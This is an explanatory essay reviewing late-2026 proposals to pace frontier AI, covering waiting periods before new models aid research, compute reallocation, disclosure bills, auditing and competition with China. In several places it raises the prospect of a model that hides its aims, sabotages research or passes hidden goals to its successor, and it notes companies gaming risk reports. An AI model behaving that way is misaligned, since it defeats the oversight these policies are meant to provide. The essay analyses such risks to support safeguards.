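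On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a US law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier generally. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal that companies complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could then block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The legal duty would therefore begin before most of the dangers that can arise inside a company.

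Amodei wants a federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving stricter state laws in place, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Companies that complied with the bill would still be liable for harm caused by their own carelessness. Liability gives them a reason to fix dangers that legislators failed to foresee, but it mostly takes effect after the harm is done, which is too late for a catastrophe.

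Amodei rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, disputes the last point. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, and wants the US to pause research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

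### Waiting before a model helps with research

Under Amodei's speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic calls its own 14-day wait an experiment. According to The Straits Times, Amodei thinks even 14 days is enough to stop a new model from starting work on its successor straight away.

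A LessWrong post by annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how a stricter rule could operate:

1. During training, the developer takes a snapshot of the model and sends an auditor its hash, a short code that identifies that exact set of parameters.
2. A waiting period begins, of ten days at first and perhaps up to 90 later.
3. Until it ends, staff may use the snapshot only for safety testing, though the developer can keep training it.
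4. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named snapshot early to deal with a specific incident.

The rule would apply once any snapshot was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so it combines a measured capability with an event. It lets training continue because developers would take fewer snapshots if each one halted training, leaving testers with less to examine.

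A waiting period is meant to give people time to notice a model's hidden aims or bad habits before the model can affect its successor. It doesn't stop anyone from stealing the model's parameters. Neither version would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were taking part in tests, which both versions allow.

It would delay progress by much less than its own length, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. The delay from each new model is roughly:

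Delay = waiting period × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

The speed-up is how much faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. If research goes 10% faster, a 60-day wait sets it back only about five days.

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

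The delay adds up over several generations of models. The wait has the most effect when each model greatly speeds up research, which is also when people most need time to check it. Amodei's comparison with a control rod in a nuclear reactor is apt in this respect.

### Limiting research to older models

In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested making companies wait much longer, perhaps nine months after a model finishes training, before using it for AI research. If time horizons double every four months, the newest model allowed in research would have about 20% of the best model's time horizon, compared with about 60% under a 90-day wait.

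This would slow research and postpone the time when an AI system doing the research could sabotage it or give its successor hidden aims. Engineers would also have nine months of experience with a model before they let it work on the next one.

The rule needn't delay public release. A company could sell its newest model while its own researchers used an older one. *Beware delaying public deployment* recommended something similar, that models be released before they are used in AI research. Outsiders would see the best models sooner. But foreign rivals could pay for access to an American model and use it for research that American companies weren't allowed to do with it, unless the developer managed to block such requests.

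### Moving computing power from research to customers

Another way to slow the arrival of new capabilities is to limit the computing power that companies use to develop them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log and classify every job on their computers and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. The companies would then shift computing power from capabilities research to customers and safety. The table shows their example. The shares don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

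| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, customers get about 2.7 times as much computing power, while capabilities research gets less than a third of what it had. Firms could adopt existing AI faster and defenders could run more of it, even as new abilities arrived more slowly. A pause on all AI would slow this wider use as well as the new abilities. If pacing becomes necessary, Fist and colleagues would also prefer to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or wider use of existing AI.

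But faster adoption also brings forward the dangers that follow it, such as the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A government that wanted both kinds of protection would still have to protect workers and keep people in charge of important decisions.

A percentage limit also loosens as a company grows. If a limit cuts capabilities research from 64% to 15% of a company's computing power, that research will return to its old absolute level once the company has about 4.3 times as many chips (64 ÷ 15). Higher sales could pay for some of those chips. Regulators would therefore have to keep lowering the percentage or set an absolute limit.

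Lifland and colleagues propose a stricter split, with at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes. Regulators would adjust these percentages after measuring what the models could do. Requiring publication would avoid some arguments about what counts as safety research, because a company that has to share its results has little reason to label valuable capabilities work as safety.

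### How much time the proposals would buy

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much a waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). The table compares their figures with the project's own.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
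| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
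| 15% limit on computing power for capabilities research | The "intelligence explosion" | About 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

On these figures, only the limit on computing power would gain the year or two Amodei hoped for. But the estimates aren't independent, because they all come from the AI Futures Project or its model. Lifland stresses that his figures are medians of very wide ranges. He also assumes that the 60–90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which is generous because Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models.

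Anthropic's six-week delay gained almost no time in this model because the company's other research continued. The delay may still have made its next AI system safer, since the company used the time to improve security and alignment. A waiting period should likewise be judged partly on what testers find during it, which none of these estimates measures.

### Requiring companies to disclose automated research

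*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to disclose AI's role in building their new models. Governments need this information to know when a duty based on automated research should begin, though disclosure alone wouldn't slow anything down.

Fist and colleagues want companies to voluntarily publish more about how AI progress happens and how much research they have automated, but would require disclosure only for matters such as risk management and incidents. This protects trade secrets better than requiring all of it would. But a company could then choose not to disclose how much AI was speeding up its work, which is the figure a regulator would most need.

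Two federal bills from the summer of 2026 address internal models. The FRONTIER Act would require regular confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would apply based on capability, covering an internal model that had shown, without prompting, that it could "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. This would include a model nobody planned to sell, though the developer would probably be the first to know that it qualified.

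In late November Amodei was still outlining what a federal law should contain, and Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that senators were calling for action. The White House accord that leading companies signed in September encourages outside evaluation but has no legal force.

### Competition with China

A US law would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, which could then catch up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's November essay, makes this objection and cites Amodei's own estimate that US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a 126-day delay would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead, and a one-year delay would use up all of it.

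Lifland and colleagues reply that American restraint would slow China too. Chinese companies train models on the answers of American ones and could steal American methods, so they would have less to copy if American companies held back. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American models, which Lifland and colleagues don't estimate. Amodei would protect the American lead with tighter controls on chips and better defences against copying and theft. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

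These replies work fairly well for a short wait, but not for the many years of slower progress that Lifland thinks necessary. He accepts that such a long slowdown would probably require an agreement with China.

The first reactions were discouraging. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. But the two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline does not limit the pace of development, but any agreement on pace would need similar channels for each side to raise suspected violations.

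### Who checks, and who decides

Outsiders can't currently verify even a voluntary delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next training run or will see the run begin. Anthropic's 14-day delay also exempts safety work, and the company decides what counts as safety work.

A legal version would face the same problem. A hash filed with an auditor proves that a snapshot existed by a certain date, but not that staff left it alone afterwards. To prove that, the auditor would need records of what ran on the company's computers, as Larsen and Dean propose. Such records would make it harder to secretly break a waiting period or a limit on computing power. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't precisely define research on capabilities, so auditors would still have to settle many borderline cases.

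Mowshowitz expects that companies can game risk reports, and says embedded evaluators haven't received all the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised. Reports and audits will achieve little if a company can fail them without consequences.

But a regulator strong enough to impose consequences could also misuse its power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan would give officials a kill switch with no one to control them. He also expects large companies to write the rules and shut out smaller competitors. Limiting the law to the few developers with the most capable models would protect small companies, but not new companies that compete with those developers.

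A law is most open to misuse when officials have to judge danger directly. Lifland and colleagues imagine a law that limits each company to less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month. They regard a limit on risk as the best system in principle, but warn that it would be vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. Even if someone could measure the risk, a company at the limit would run about an 11% risk over a year (1 − 0.99¹²).

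Officials would have to make fewer judgements about whether a model is dangerous if the basic duties didn't depend on a dangerous test result. A law could require every frontier developer to secure its model before training produces anything worth stealing, and to isolate agents before giving them tools. Training a model and giving an agent tools both leave records that an auditor can check. Measured capabilities would determine only how strict the safeguards had to be, so a company that disputed a test result would still have basic protections in place during the dispute.
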